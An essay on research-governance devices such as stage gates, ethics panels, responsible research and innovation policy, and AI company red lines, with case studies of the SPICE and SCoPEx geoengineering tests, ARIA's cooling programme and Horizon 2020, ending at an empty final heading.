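# Institutional devices meant to put deliberation before technical success

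## What the devices are and how their effect can be judged

Research funders, universities, scientific conferences and technology companies have procedures meant to make scientists and engineers consider, before they have shown that a project is feasible, whether it should go ahead. Some are forms that researchers fill in, some are panels that can withhold funding, and others are rules in which a company names something it will not build. They exist in fields as different as climate engineering, virology and artificial intelligence (AI).

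### Oppenheimer's order of events

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where the first atomic bombs were designed, described technical success coming before deliberation. He was testifying in 1954 at a closed hearing on his security clearance, which the US Atomic Energy Commission had suspended in December 1953. He told the board that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that you argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He said this had happened with the atomic bomb. He did not think anybody had opposed making it, and the debates were about what to do with it afterwards. The commission revoked his clearance after the hearing, a decision the Secretary of Energy vacated in 2022. The commission published a redacted transcript in June 1954, and the Department of Energy released the full text in 2014 as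 the nineteen-volume *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*.

Oppenheimer was explaining his own record on the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 a committee of scientific advisers that he chaired had recommended against an all-out effort to build one, partly on moral grounds. The design at the time was clumsy and might never have worked. Early in 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a far better one, and the programme became, in Oppenheimer's words, "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". That left the military, political and humane questions of what to do with the weapon once the country had it. He added that he could hardly imagine the 1949 report having the same tone if the committee had known then what it learned by 1951.

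### The Collingridge dilemma

Asking the question earlier means answering it with less knowledge of the technology's effects. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980, and others now call it the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, change has become slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper on AI regulation, quotes his summary of the first half of the dilemma: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

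Technologies become harder to control later partly because money has been sunk into them and partly because people come to have a stake in them. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes constituencies that form around a technology and gain an interest in keeping it going. Collingridge named further obstacles, which Genus and Stirling (2018) think later writers have neglected (*Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Competition between firms or countries can narrow into a race to perfect one design, so that nobody explores the alternatives. Experts with a stake in a technology can shield it from criticism. Projects with long lead times, large units and heavy capital needs are costly to correct if the original decision was wrong.

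The timing of a review therefore involves a trade-off. A panel that reads a grant proposal can redirect the work while only the plan needs rewriting, but its members are judging something that does not yet exist. A conference reviewer can see from the finished paper what the system does, but by then the group has spent the money and written the code. In AI there may be even less time to intervene, since companies deploy systems continuously and may recognise a harm only after it has become serious.

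Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. In Genus and Stirling's reconstruction, he advised keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions whose errors show up quickly and are easy to correct, and moving in small steps. A stage gate, a checkpoint where a project must meet stated criteria before the funder releases money for the next stage, follows the same logic. Genus and Stirling also report the criticism that the division into early and late is too simple because researchers work out much of what a technology is for while they are building it. This is a reason to intervene during the work as well as before it.

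The dilemma does not quite cover Oppenheimer's case. Collingridge was concerned with decision-makers who lack knowledge or leverage. The 1949 committee had a fair idea of what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city and gave its advice before anyone had a workable design, but by its chairman's account, a good design would still have weakened the objection. Better forecasting helps with ignorance but does much less to counter the attraction of a good design. To do that, a device probably needs some power to hold people to an answer they gave before the work became exciting.

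### Moment and power

That power varies widely. The weakest devices only require the researcher to write or talk about consequences, and nobody acts on the answer. An adviser gives an opinion that someone else is free to ignore. Some bodies can make money, publication or release depend on changes to the work, and a few can refuse outright. The table sorts the main devices by when they apply and by the greatest power they formally give anyone.

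| Moment | Device | Most it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before funding and during the work | Responsible research and innovation (RRI), a policy of considering purposes, consequences and public views while the work can still change | Mostly prompt | European Union research programme, 2014 to 2020 |
| Before funding | Ethics review board, a panel that examines research for ethical problems | Set conditions before money flows | Stanford's Ethics and Society Review |
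| Before funding and during the work | Expert review of dangerous experiments; voluntary halts | Refuse money; stop work | High-risk biology |
| Between stages of a funded project | Stage gate | Refuse money for the next stage | SPICE, a British climate-engineering project |
| During the work | Social scientists and ethics discussions in the laboratory | Prompt | Laboratory collaborations |
| At publication | Broader impact statement, a passage on a paper's possible good and bad consequences for society | Prompt | The AI conference NeurIPS in 2020 |
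| At publication | Ethics flag, a peer reviewer's mark of ethical concern | Advise the organisers, who can set conditions or reject | AI conference peer review |
| Before release of a product | Ethics council; red line, a rule an organisation sets for itself on what it will not build or when it will stop | Advise (council); refuse (red line) | Google |
| During training of an AI model | Red line | Stop training | Anthropic |
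| During training or before release | Capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers safeguards or a halt | Set conditions; stop | OpenAI |

A device's formal power can overstate its effect. A conference can reject a paper, but the authors still have the working system it describes. AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that link each capability threshold to the measures the company says it will take. These measures can include a complete halt, which is as strong as any power in the table, but the company wrote the policy and can rewrite it. A device's scope also limits its effect. A US institutional review board (IRB) can forbid a study, but its task is to protect research participants, not society at large, so a project that threatens only outsiders may pass without difficulty.

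### Four levels of effect

What a device achieves can differ from what it permits. Its effect can be judged at four levels: more reflection, a change of wording, a change of safeguards and a change of project. For example, a university group might apply for money to build software that picks out named people in street-camera footage, and the funder might send the proposal to an ethics panel.

The panel's questions might lead to a long conversation at the group's weekly meeting about who would buy such software. Two doctoral students might come away uneasy, while the plan, the data and the code would not change. The group would have reflected more, but only someone who attended the meeting or interviewed the group later would know.

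A change of wording is visible in a proposal, but it doesn't show that the project has changed. A group can put "public safety analytics" in the title, add a paragraph on misuse by authoritarian governments, and still build exactly what it had planned.

If the group changes the safeguards, the software still identifies strangers in a crowd. But the group trains it on photographs of people who consented, measures its error rates separately by sex and skin tone, and licenses it only to buyers who log every search.

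A change of project means that the group doesn't build software for identifying strangers, or builds it later. The group might instead count people in a crowd without storing faces, wait until the city has passed a law on camera searches, or return the money.

A practical test for borderline cases is to ask what the finished system can do, whatever the documents say. A licence that bars police forces from buying the software leaves its ability intact, so it counts as a safeguard. Redesigning the system so that it can only match a phone's owner to one stored image removes the ability, which makes it a change of project. The RRI literature has a related idea, "responsiveness", which one definition cited by Genus and Stirling describes as the "capacity to change shape or direction". They warn that RRI can narrow to deciding how to follow a path already chosen, with less attention to which path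 to choose. In the invented case, that would mean taking great care over consent forms and search logs for a system whose purpose nobody had questioned.

The levels are not ranked by merit. Some projects need only better safeguards, and a panel that frightens researchers away from valuable work changes the project but does harm. One level also need not lead to the next, since a refusal can end a project without anyone in the group reflecting.

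### Why a change of project is hard to see

Wording is the easiest thing to study, since anyone can compare two versions of a text, but it is poor evidence of anything further. Some of the clearest demonstrations come from political pressure on American science, which is not an ethics device but poses the same measurement problem. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder, directed staff to have language about diversity, equity and inclusion removed from awards that did not support such activities. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, followed 37,790 continuing awards through the change. NIH sorts its spending into categories using software that processes award texts. Among continuing projects in the minority health research category, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in the category, compared with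 15.7% of those whose new summaries dropped every mention of a racial or ethnic group. The projects kept their funding, but anyone relying on the official totals would have concluded that a body of research had shrunk, when the demonstrated change was in how it was described.

Xie and colleagues looked for records that the edits had not touched, such as who had enrolled in the linked clinical trials and how librarians had indexed the resulting articles. These showed that the projects had involved the populations before 2025, but the researchers could not tell from the edited record whether the work changed afterwards. In 49 of 70 summaries that had lost a population's name, reviewers found that the aims had also been rewritten, which might reflect new plans or only more thorough editing. Similarly, when an ethics panel points to its improved proposals, the research may have changed or only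 its description. Code, data purchases and trial registrations would be better evidence.

Abandoned projects are harder to detect because they usually leave no paper to compare, but researchers can be asked about them. For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Kempner surveyed researchers whose NIH grants, many of them on sexual behaviour and drug use, had been attacked in Congress in 2003. NIH defended every grant and withdrew none. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said they now removed "red flag" words from titles and abstracts; one wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Another 7% had reframed studies to make them less politically sensitive, and 17% had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them. A search of the funder's database could at best have found the changed wording, since it would not include proposals that were never submitted.

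Answers of this kind have weaknesses too. About half of the researchers Kempner approached did not reply, and she had no comparison group of researchers unaffected by the controversy. Her respondents were at least admitting to something unflattering. But a researcher who says that an ethics review improved a project is also praising the project, and researchers tend to think well of their own conduct. In *Bounded research ethicality*, Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024) asked 11,050 researchers in Sweden how well they followed good research practice compared with others in their field. About 44% rated themselves better than their peers, 55% equal and fewer than 1% worse.

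*The Researchers' View of Scientific Rigor*, a survey of animal researchers, allows a rough check of such claims against publications. Respondents said they had reported randomisation (assigning animals to groups by chance) in 44% of their latest papers, whereas reviews of the published literature generally found it in 27%. The figures for sample size calculation were 18% and 0.5%. Respondents may have exaggerated, or careful researchers may have been more likely to answer a survey about rigour. This second possibility matters at least as much for ethics devices. A laboratory that volunteers to host a social scientist and later changes its plans may have members who would have changed them anyway.

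A comparison with similar researchers whom the device did not reach would settle the matter. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) make a comparison of this kind in *Science under Threat?*, again with political pressure as the cause. After lists of words flagged by the US government became public in early 2025, they compared economists at American universities that depend heavily on federal money with economists at less dependent ones, and also with economists in Britain. They used working papers, which appear close to the time of writing. The share of papers using flagged words in the context of gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points at the dependent universities relative to the other American ones. About half of that decline came from papers whose main research question concerned those subjects, so it probably involved more than a switch to synonyms. The evidence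 is limited because a measure based on flagged words can miss papers that treat the same question in other words. When Rohner and colleagues classified authors only by their own university, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

Ethics devices can seldom be judged by comparing people subject to them with people who are not, because a conference usually imposes a new requirement on every author in the same year, and a company has only one policy at a time. A funder could create such a comparison by introducing a review for some grant calls before others, or by assigning it by lottery, and then tracking what both groups built.

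Even if a device's effect on one project is measured well, another group may still build the same technology. The competition that Collingridge described makes this more likely where many teams are pursuing the same design. If the university group in the invented case returns its funding and a company sells equivalent software a year later, the panel has changed what those researchers built, but it has delayed the software's effect on people walking past the cameras by at most a year.

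## The SPICE balloon test: a research funder's checkpoint

In 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, held a "sandpit" on geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate to counteract global warming. At a sandpit, researchers devise projects in workshops, and mentors who cannot receive the money themselves recommend which to fund. One project from this sandpit, SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), won a grant of £1.6 million. *Canceled*, Cressey's 2012 article for *Nature*, reports that the mentor David Manning found the project novel, exciting and risky, and said that "as an experiment, it was crying out to be done". Oppenheimer had described a similar attraction to technical work. But the funders required the most eye-catching part of SPICE to pass a checkpoint before the experiment could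 go ahead.

### The balloon and the gate

Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Mount Pinatubo's eruption in 1991 lowered the average temperature by about 0.5°C for about two years. SPICE was meant to investigate whether people could imitate the effect. Some of its researchers looked for particles that would scatter a lot of sunlight and do little harm, and others modelled the consequences for the climate. Engineers at Cambridge worked on how to deliver the particles, which they imagined doing through a 20-kilometre pipe held up by a giant helium balloon.

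The engineers wanted to try a one-twentieth-scale version outdoors. A tethered balloon would lift a hose one kilometre above a deserted field, and a pump would send up 150 litres of water, about two bathfuls. The test could not affect the climate. The team wanted to record how the balloon and hose moved in the wind and use the data to improve its computer models of the full-size system.

Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo (2013), in *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research*, recount that the universities' ethics committees approved the SPICE balloon test, provided that it was safe and legal. Matthew Watson, a volcanologist at Bristol, led SPICE, and Kirsty Kuo worked on it. The test had no human participants for the committees to protect. The research councils nevertheless withheld the money for the balloon until the team had satisfied a panel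 on five criteria.

The panel's chair, the social scientist Phil Macnaghten, later described its work in slides titled *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body* (2023). The panel's members were an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, a representative of civil society and two social scientists. They met in June 2011, and the table lists their verdicts.

| Criterion | Verdict | Dimension of responsible innovation |
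|---|---|---|
| The test is safe, and the team has identified and managed the main risks | Passed | None given |
| The test complies with the relevant regulations | Passed | None given |
| The team communicates the nature and purpose of the project clearly | Passed, pending further work | Reflexivity |
| The team has described future applications and impacts, and has a way to review them as information emerges | Passed, pending further work | Anticipation, responsiveness |
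| The team has ways to understand what the public and stakeholders think of those applications and impacts | Passed, pending further work | Inclusion |

The project did not fail any criterion outright. For the last three, the panel asked for a better communications plan, including one for people living near the site, and for consultation with interested groups such as environmental organisations. It also wanted the team to keep a "living document" on the risks, ethics and social aspects of reflecting sunlight.

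The dimensions in the last column come from *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013), which became one of the standard statements of the approach that European research funding also adopted. Anticipation means considering the possible effects of the work, intended and unintended. Reflexivity means examining the commitments and assumptions built into it. Inclusion means involving users, stakeholders and the wider public. Responsiveness means being able to change direction, and also covers answering outside questions. Macnaghten matched the dimensions to the criteria in the slides. He assigned no dimension to safety and legality, which any funder would have checked anyway. The fit between the other criteria and the framework is not independent evidence for the framework, because Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten developed it partly through SPICE, and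 Owen had designed the project's stage gate.

As worded, none of the criteria covers whether anyone should develop a way of dimming sunlight. A team could meet the third criterion by explaining its purpose clearly, even if the purpose was bad, and the fifth by having a sound method for finding out what people thought, even if they hated the idea. On paper, then, the gate tested whether the team had deliberated properly. It had leverage over the project because the councils would not release the money until the deliberation was done.

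### What the public said

The councils relied on a public dialogue for half of the fifth criterion. Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project*. They brought together 32 people in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham for a day and a half each. Recruiters had told participants only that they would discuss responses to climate change. On the first day the participants learned about several kinds of geoengineering, including stratospheric particles. On the second they heard about the balloon, drew up their own questions and put them to a member of the Cambridge team.

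Almost all participants were willing to let the test go ahead, provided it was safe and SPICE was open about it, but very few were comfortable with using the technology itself. They worried that it did nothing about the cause of climate change, that it was unnatural, and that countries which had never agreed on emissions would not agree on this. Some also objected to the order of the work; one thought the researchers should find out whether the particles would do any good before spending money on a way to deliver them.

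Pidgeon and colleagues warned the panel not to read acceptance of the test as support for the technology. The result also depended on how they had described the test. They presented it as a limited piece of research, and participants' attitudes softened noticeably between the first day and the second. In seven discussion groups that Macnaghten ran himself, on sunlight reflection in general, people were much more doubtful, and many suspected that nobody could know the technology's effects without deploying it. The dialogue also excluded committed campaigners by design. The panel accepted the dialogue as meeting the public half of the criterion and told the team to talk to those campaigners.

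### Why the balloon stayed on the ground

The team seems to have treated the June verdict as permission to carry on preparing. On 14 September 2011, at the British Science Festival, it announced the date and place of the test. On 29 September EPSRC announced a six-month delay to allow more engagement with stakeholders. In *Good governance for geoengineering*, Macnaghten and Owen (2011) wrote that nobody should have announced a date before the team had met the criteria, and that the framework should have been in place before the project was conceived. Watson broadly agreed, but said the researchers had needed clearer signals of the coming gate.

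Campaigners had meanwhile organised against the test. They handed in a petition from more than 50 organisations on the day EPSRC announced the delay, according to the *Mail & Guardian*'s *Scientists criticise geo-engineering projects* (2011). Mike Childs of Friends of the Earth accepted that there might have been other reasons for the delay but thought the outcry had "undoubtedly" made the funders think. Watson denied that the outcry was the direct cause. The day after the announcement, he had written on his blog, The Reluctant Geoengineer, that the panel had recommended the delay and that the SPICE scientists supported it (*Testbed delay*, 2011).

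The press quoted Watson as saying that the decision came before the "really deep green" movement got involved. In *DECC response to HOME as reported by geoengineeringpolitics blog* (2011), he corrected this to say that it came before the campaigners' letter arrived. The letter therefore did not cause the postponement, but the panel and the funder could still have known that opposition was growing. The panel asked for more consultation in June and for a delay in September, a fortnight after a much-publicised launch, and may well have noticed the publicity.

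During the delay the team commissioned 29 interviews, with 12 people from environmental and humanitarian organisations, 11 scientists and 6 others, and held a workshop for 15. Stilgoe and colleagues found that nearly everyone agreed the balloon was harmless but deserved further debate. Interviewees raised objections that the safety criterion did not cover. One said, "The purpose was the problem," and another saw the test as a step that brought deployment closer.

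In May 2012 the team called the test off. Watson published his reasons in The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Testbed news* (2012), stressing that the partners' decision was unanimous but the explanation was his own. His first reason was the lack of international agreements governing such research. Even a harmless demonstration felt "somewhat premature" to him, though many in SPICE disagreed. His second was a patent application on the delivery technology, filed before anyone had proposed SPICE. The team had learned of it only a year into the project, and it caused Watson and others "significant discomfort". Finally, he argued that these issues would take time to discuss, and the balloon data were becoming less useful to the modellers as the grant ran down, so another postponement would amount to cancellation.

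The patent application was awkward because the applicants were Peter Davidson, a consultant who had been a mentor at the sandpit, and Hugh Hunt, the Cambridge engineer working on the balloon. Davidson said that he had stayed out of the sandpit's discussions of SPICE and had told EPSRC he might have some intellectual property. Tim Kruger, another mentor, told Cressey that he had not known of the application and was unhappy to learn of it. A later EPSRC review, quoted by Geoengineering Politics in *Review Clears SPICE Project* (2012), found the funding decisions sound and no evidence that anyone had used a position for personal gain. EPSRC accepted, however, that an observer might have perceived a conflict of interest.

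Hunt explained the cancellation differently. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*, he said that EPSRC had forbidden the team to spend the money without its approval and had been very slow to decide, and that the team had "had enough of waiting". He considered patents normal in engineering and did not think this one hindered SPICE. Hunt was named on the patent application, so he had some reason to blame the wait. But Peter Cox, who had directed the sandpit, also stressed the gate, saying that it had never been cleared and that this was sufficient reason to postpone the test. Pidgeon and colleagues, however, attributed the cancellation primarily to the patent.

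These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. The gate stopped the balloon from flying in autumn 2011, when the team was ready and keen, but it did not refuse the test. If the patent had never surfaced, the panel might have approved the test in 2012. SPICE had begun in 2010 and its members heard about the patent a year later, so without the gate the test could well have been over before the application became an issue. The delay allowed time for the patent to come to light and for Watson's doubts to affect the outcome, while the data became less valuable. Intellectual property was not among the gate's five criteria. Most plausibly, the gate was necessary for the outcome but not sufficient.

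### What the gate changed

The outdoor test did not happen, which changed the project's substance rather than its wording, but the test was a small part of the project. Hunt said that "almost all of SPICE" was going ahead as normal, including computer modelling of the pumping, the strength of the pipe and the movement of the balloon. In place of the balloon, his group flew kites, without water, to see how wind affected the string. John Shepherd, who had chaired the Royal Society's 2009 report on geoengineering, called the balloon "an optional extra" to scientifically more important work. In terms of what the finished system could do, SPICE was still working towards a design for a 20-kilometre pipe, but with poorer data. Hunt also hoped to fly a test later, outside SPICE.

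The philosopher Harald Stelzer regards the episode as a warning against public participation. In *Responsible Innovation and Climate Engineering* (2020), he argues that participation can set research back, that the parties may not agree on what the problem is, and that the more powerful can dominate the discussion. He would return the ethical assessment of climate engineering to experts while the field is at this early stage. His general worry is reasonable, but the dates don't support his claim that the additional participation caused the petition. Campaigners delivered it on the day EPSRC announced the delay, before the team had held its interviews and workshop with stakeholders.

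A more troubling side effect is that researchers may relabel their work to avoid review. SPICE attracted scrutiny because it openly called itself geoengineering research. Stilgoe and colleagues contrast it with E-PEACE, an outdoor experiment on cloud formation from about the same time, which was clearly relevant to geoengineering but did not use the name and received less scrutiny. If a checkpoint applies only to work that declares a controversial purpose, a cautious researcher can avoid it by describing the same experiment as climate science.

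### SCoPEx

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) spent longer under review than SPICE and also never flew. Stelzer described the plan in early 2020 as a steerable balloon that would rise to 20 kilometres, release about 100 grams of calcium carbonate in small plumes, then turn back to measure how the particles dispersed. It was more ambitious than SPICE because it would have put reflective particles into the stratosphere, though far too few to affect the climate.

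Harvard set up an external advisory committee for the experiment in 2019. The team then planned a first flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, to test the equipment without releasing anything. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, joined Swedish environmental groups in objecting. The next month, the committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and the flight did not take place. In March 2024 Harvard announced that the lead researcher, Frank Keutsch, was no longer pursuing the experiment.

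As with SPICE, the obstacle was consultation rather than physical danger, and the project was postponed and then ended without anyone formally refusing permission. The committee's role is harder to establish, because Keutsch's decision came three years after its advice, and researchers drop projects for many reasons. The two cases suggest that a delay can easily end a small outdoor test, because such tests depend on a season, a site and a few enthusiastic people, and all three can be lost while the project waits.

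### ARIA's cooling experiments

Britain has since returned to outdoor research on a much larger scale. In May 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, announced the teams in its Exploring Climate Cooling programme. The programme has £56.8 million, about 35 times the SPICE grant before inflation, and ARIA counts 22 funded teams. Most of them work with models, observations or indoor tests. ARIA lists five outdoor experiments:

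- one on thickening Arctic sea ice by pumping seawater onto it
- two on whether sprayed seawater makes clouds more reflective
- one on whether electric charge does so
- one that exposes milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere and brings all of it back to the ground

The dust experiment examines how candidate particles behave at altitude without releasing any, a question close to those behind SPICE and SCoPEx. If a panel demanded that design, it would be a good example of a changed safeguard, but nothing ARIA has published shows where the idea came from.

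An independent environmental assessment must be published before an outdoor experiment begins, and the team must involve the local community in designing the experiment. An oversight committee then judges whether that involvement was adequate and makes a recommendation. ARIA publishes the recommendation and its leadership's final decision, and says that an experiment will be halted if monitoring finds unexpected effects.

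The committee says in *A note on the announcement of Exploring Climate Cooling R&D Creators* (2025) that "we do not have the power to prevent or withdraw funding". It can advise against an experiment unless the team makes changes, and it can criticise ARIA in public. The difference from SPICE is smaller than this suggests, because the SPICE panel also only made recommendations. Those had force because the research councils followed them and withheld the money, and ARIA could do the same. The committee reports that ARIA took up its suggestions during selection, including the added safeguard of extra money for public engagement. It does not say that its advice led ARIA to drop a project.

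The committee's advice can come late. It sent its recommendations on the 2026 series of ice experiments on 9 December 2025, when the series was due to start in January. ARIA's chief executive replied on 18 December in a letter headed *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025). By February a team was running pumps on the ice at Cambridge Bay in northern Canada, as a photograph shows in *Exploring Climate Cooling* (2026), an update by the programme's director, Symes. An experiment can still be stopped three weeks before it starts, but there is little time to redesign it.

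The campaigning organisation ETC Group, which had also opposed SPICE, finds the arrangement far too weak. It objects that Parliament exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act and that ARIA's funding decisions need no peer review (ETC Group, 2026). The exemption is real, but ARIA does answer requests under separate environmental information rules, and it listed its outdoor experiments in one such answer. The timing is also open to criticism. The Natural Environment Research Council paid for a new public dialogue on reflecting sunlight, *Solar radiation modification*, which ran from autumn 2025 to spring 2026. The SPICE dialogue had reported to the panel before the panel decided on the balloon, whereas the new one began months after ARIA had chosen its projects, so it could influence the outdoor tests but not which projects were funded.

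By mid-2026, the ice project was the only one of the five to have tested outdoors with ARIA's money. ARIA reported that the project had completed a first year of testing at sites in Canada. Up to three small experiments were planned for the United Kingdom. According to SRM360's *ARIA-funded Outdoor Experiments*, one of the seawater projects was to begin in a cloud chamber in Manchester and move outside only if approved.

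The lack of rules that Watson listed first among his reasons in 2012 persists. In *Who decides?*, published in November 2026, ARIA wrote that there was still no agreement on who would decide whether to use such technologies. Researchers it funds had asked 35 academics, policy specialists and campaigners to play governments and other parties in three simulated crises over stratospheric particles. The players could not agree on rules in any of the three, and some of the "governments" used the blurred line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments. ARIA treats the lack of rules as a subject to study alongside the outdoor tests, whereas Watson treated it as a reason to keep a balloon on the ground.

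## The European Union's responsible research programme, 2014 to 2020

The SPICE panel examined one project. The European Commission tried to spread similar thinking across all of Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme for 2014 to 2020, which had a budget of nearly €80 billion. It declared responsible research and innovation (RRI) a "cross-cutting issue", a concern for every part of the programme.

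### From a definition to a list of keys

René von Schomberg, a philosopher who worked at the Commission, supplied the best-known definition. In *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* (2013), he described a "transparent, interactive process" in which innovators and the rest of society respond to each other to make innovation and its marketable products ethically acceptable, sustainable and desirable for society. In a 2020 interview, *Responsible Innovation*, he said that innovation should be "directed or redirected" towards socially desirable objectives, which means RRI has to change some projects and not only their descriptions.

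The European Commission turned responsible research and innovation (RRI) into something its officials could administer. Its *Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2014–2015* (2013) first gives RRI a general aim, which is to anticipate the implications of research and what society expects of it. It then lists what this means in practice: public engagement, open access to results, gender equality, ethics and science education. Officials called these the "keys", and other Commission documents added governance as a sixth.

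The keys are easier to check than von Schomberg's definition, but they leave out much of it. The university group imagined earlier, which wanted to identify strangers in street-camera footage, could publish its papers openly, hire as many women as men, give talks in schools and obtain consent from its volunteers. It would then have done something under nearly every key and still built the software as planned. None of the keys corresponds directly to responsiveness, the dimension in the SPICE framework that concerns changing direction.

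The programme's founding law had mixed aims. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1291/2013* (2013) called for research agendas that meet citizens' concerns, but also for outreach "to generate and sustain public support for Horizon 2020". Lindner, Woolley and colleagues (2024), in *SUPER MoRRI Final Report*, describe rival justifications for responsible research and innovation (RRI). Some supporters thought science was getting out of control and hoped that RRI would provide ways to redirect it and perhaps stop it. Others thought science was heading in the right direction and wanted to keep distrustful citizens from obstructing it. A third group mainly wanted better collaboration between disciplines and with the public. Only the first group had much reason to want a device that could stop a project.

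The dedicated budget line, Science with and for Society, received about €462 million, less than 0.6% of the Horizon 2020 budget. Its first calls funded work on science education, gender equality, public engagement and the governance of responsible research and innovation (RRI), including changes to the structure of research organisations. In *Improve alignment of research policy and societal values* (2020), Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues put the investment across all of Horizon 2020 at €1.88 billion, still only about 2.4% of the budget, in more than 1,100 projects related to some dimension of RRI.

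### One proposal's route to a grant

Novitzky and colleagues found that RRI appeared in Horizon 2020's strategy documents, was less prominent in the funding calls, and was largely absent from the criteria for judging proposals. For example, a group of universities and companies seeking money for a robot that works beside people in warehouses might have responded to a call that did not mention RRI at all.

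The application form did ask some related questions. Applicants explained, where relevant, how they would take sex and gender into account in the research itself, and how they would spread the results. They also completed an ethics self-assessment on matters including human volunteers, personal data, animals and possible misuse. Independent experts then scored each proposal out of five for excellence, impact and the quality of its plan. A proposal normally needed at least three points on each criterion and ten in total.

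Responsibility was not one of the three standard criteria, so a weak paragraph on public engagement might have lowered the robot team's impact score by a fraction of a point. That fraction could decide the outcome in an oversubscribed call, but the team could make up for it with a stronger case for the robot's commercial value.

The ethics questions had more force because a separate group of experts checked the proposals that had scored well enough for funding, and could write conditions into the grant agreement or refuse clearance. For the robot, they would probably have wanted consent forms for workers taking part in trials and protection for any video of them. These conditions would have added safeguards, but the review was not set up to decide whether warehouses ought to have such robots.

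Some work was ineligible however well it scored. The regulation barred the EU from funding projects that used human embryonic stem cells without the necessary approvals from member states, or any activity that all member states prohibited. Such rules can stop a project, but they apply limits that governments have already set and do not require researchers whose work is legal to discuss its purpose.

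Proposals to the dedicated line faced a much stricter test. One 2014 call offered €1 million to €1.5 million for university teaching materials on RRI and required applicants to address all five keys, including ethics and public engagement. The requirements were therefore stricter for people writing courses about responsibility than for most of the people developing technology.

### How far the idea reached funded projects

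Novitzky and colleagues carried out the broadest check of the programme. They reviewed documents from its 19 subthemes, interviewed 257 stakeholders, and used software to analyse the stated objectives of 13,644 projects, nearly everything Horizon 2020 had funded by then. The software counted 10 to 12 words associated with each key of responsible research and innovation (RRI). The researchers concluded that people had largely referred to RRI without understanding it properly, or as an "empty signifier", and that applicants had few consistent incentives to take it into account.

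The study's evidence on incentives is stronger than its evidence on projects. Readers can check directly whether a criterion appears in the evaluation documents, and most subthemes' criteria left out the responsible research keys. Counting words in a project's objectives measures only how its writers described the project. The study also covered a single point in time, so it could not show whether any project had changed course.

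The study was part of NewHoRRIzon, a project that the Commission funded to work RRI into the rest of Horizon 2020. The expected grant under the call, *Moving from constraints to openings, from red lines to new frames*, was about €6.8 million. NewHoRRIzon ran 19 "social labs", one for each programme line, according to CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects. The labs brought together people who already shared an interest in problems of technology and society, so they could try out what willing participants might do rather than show what the programme's ordinary rules achieved.

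### What researchers and institutions reported

The Commission had also paid for a monitoring system, MoRRI, which ran until 2018. *Monitoring the evolution and benefits of responsible research and innovation in Europe* (Peter, Maier and colleagues, 2018) describes the system's 36 indicators, which include the share of research organisations with gender equality plans, the share of publications that are free to read, and whether funders consider public engagement when they assess proposals. Almost all the indicators concern activities, policies or attitudes, and none measures whether researchers dropped or redirected a project.

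A count of policies can even mislead. MoRRI found that a group of mostly eastern European countries had some of the best gender balance in science but some of the fewest measures to promote it, so a ranking based only on action plans would have put them near the bottom. Peter and colleagues suggest that these countries may have seen no problem to act on.

MoRRI came closest to measuring research direction with a survey of researchers. The survey covered people with EU funding and a control group without it that had a similar mix of disciplines and sexes. MoRRI asked both groups what benefits they had seen from activities under five of the keys. The table gives the share who said they had already observed each scientific benefit.

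| Benefit observed | EU-funded | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Greater visibility among researchers | 44% | 35% |
| New research topics | 43% | 34% |
| More relevant results | 33% | 25% |
| Better results | 31% | 23% |
| Help in raising funds | 24% | 11% |
| Less scientific misconduct | 12% | 11% |

The second row is the most interesting because a new topic changes what a researcher studies. But the topic may have been added to an otherwise unchanged project, and respondents were not asked for checkable examples. The gap between the groups is also almost the same for visibility, topics, relevance and quality. A generally more favourable attitude to RRI among EU-funded researchers would explain that pattern as well as a real effect on their choice of topics would.

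There is good reason to suspect such a difference. Only 14% of the EU-funded researchers and 7% of the control group responded, and Peter and colleagues acknowledge that people who value RRI may be more likely to apply for EU funding. Novitzky and colleagues point out that most of the EU-funded respondents did not know the concept of RRI. These respondents could still answer because the questions named particular activities, which many of them might have undertaken anyway.

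SUPER MoRRI, the successor project, ran from 2019 to 2023 and looked more closely at institutions. Of 122 research organisations, 86% had firm measures, such as compulsory approval or training, to support research ethics and integrity, while 48% had such measures for public engagement. In a separate survey of 4,180 researchers, about two thirds had worked with each kind of non-academic partner on at least a few projects in the previous three years. These figures show a good deal of activity, but not how much of it the EU programme caused.

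Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone could show this, because in complex systems with many actors and long delays it is "theoretically not possible to make definitive attribution claims". That may be true of RRI's effect on European society, but the Commission could have tested the effect of a funding rule by applying it to only some calls.

### A label, or a lasting change?

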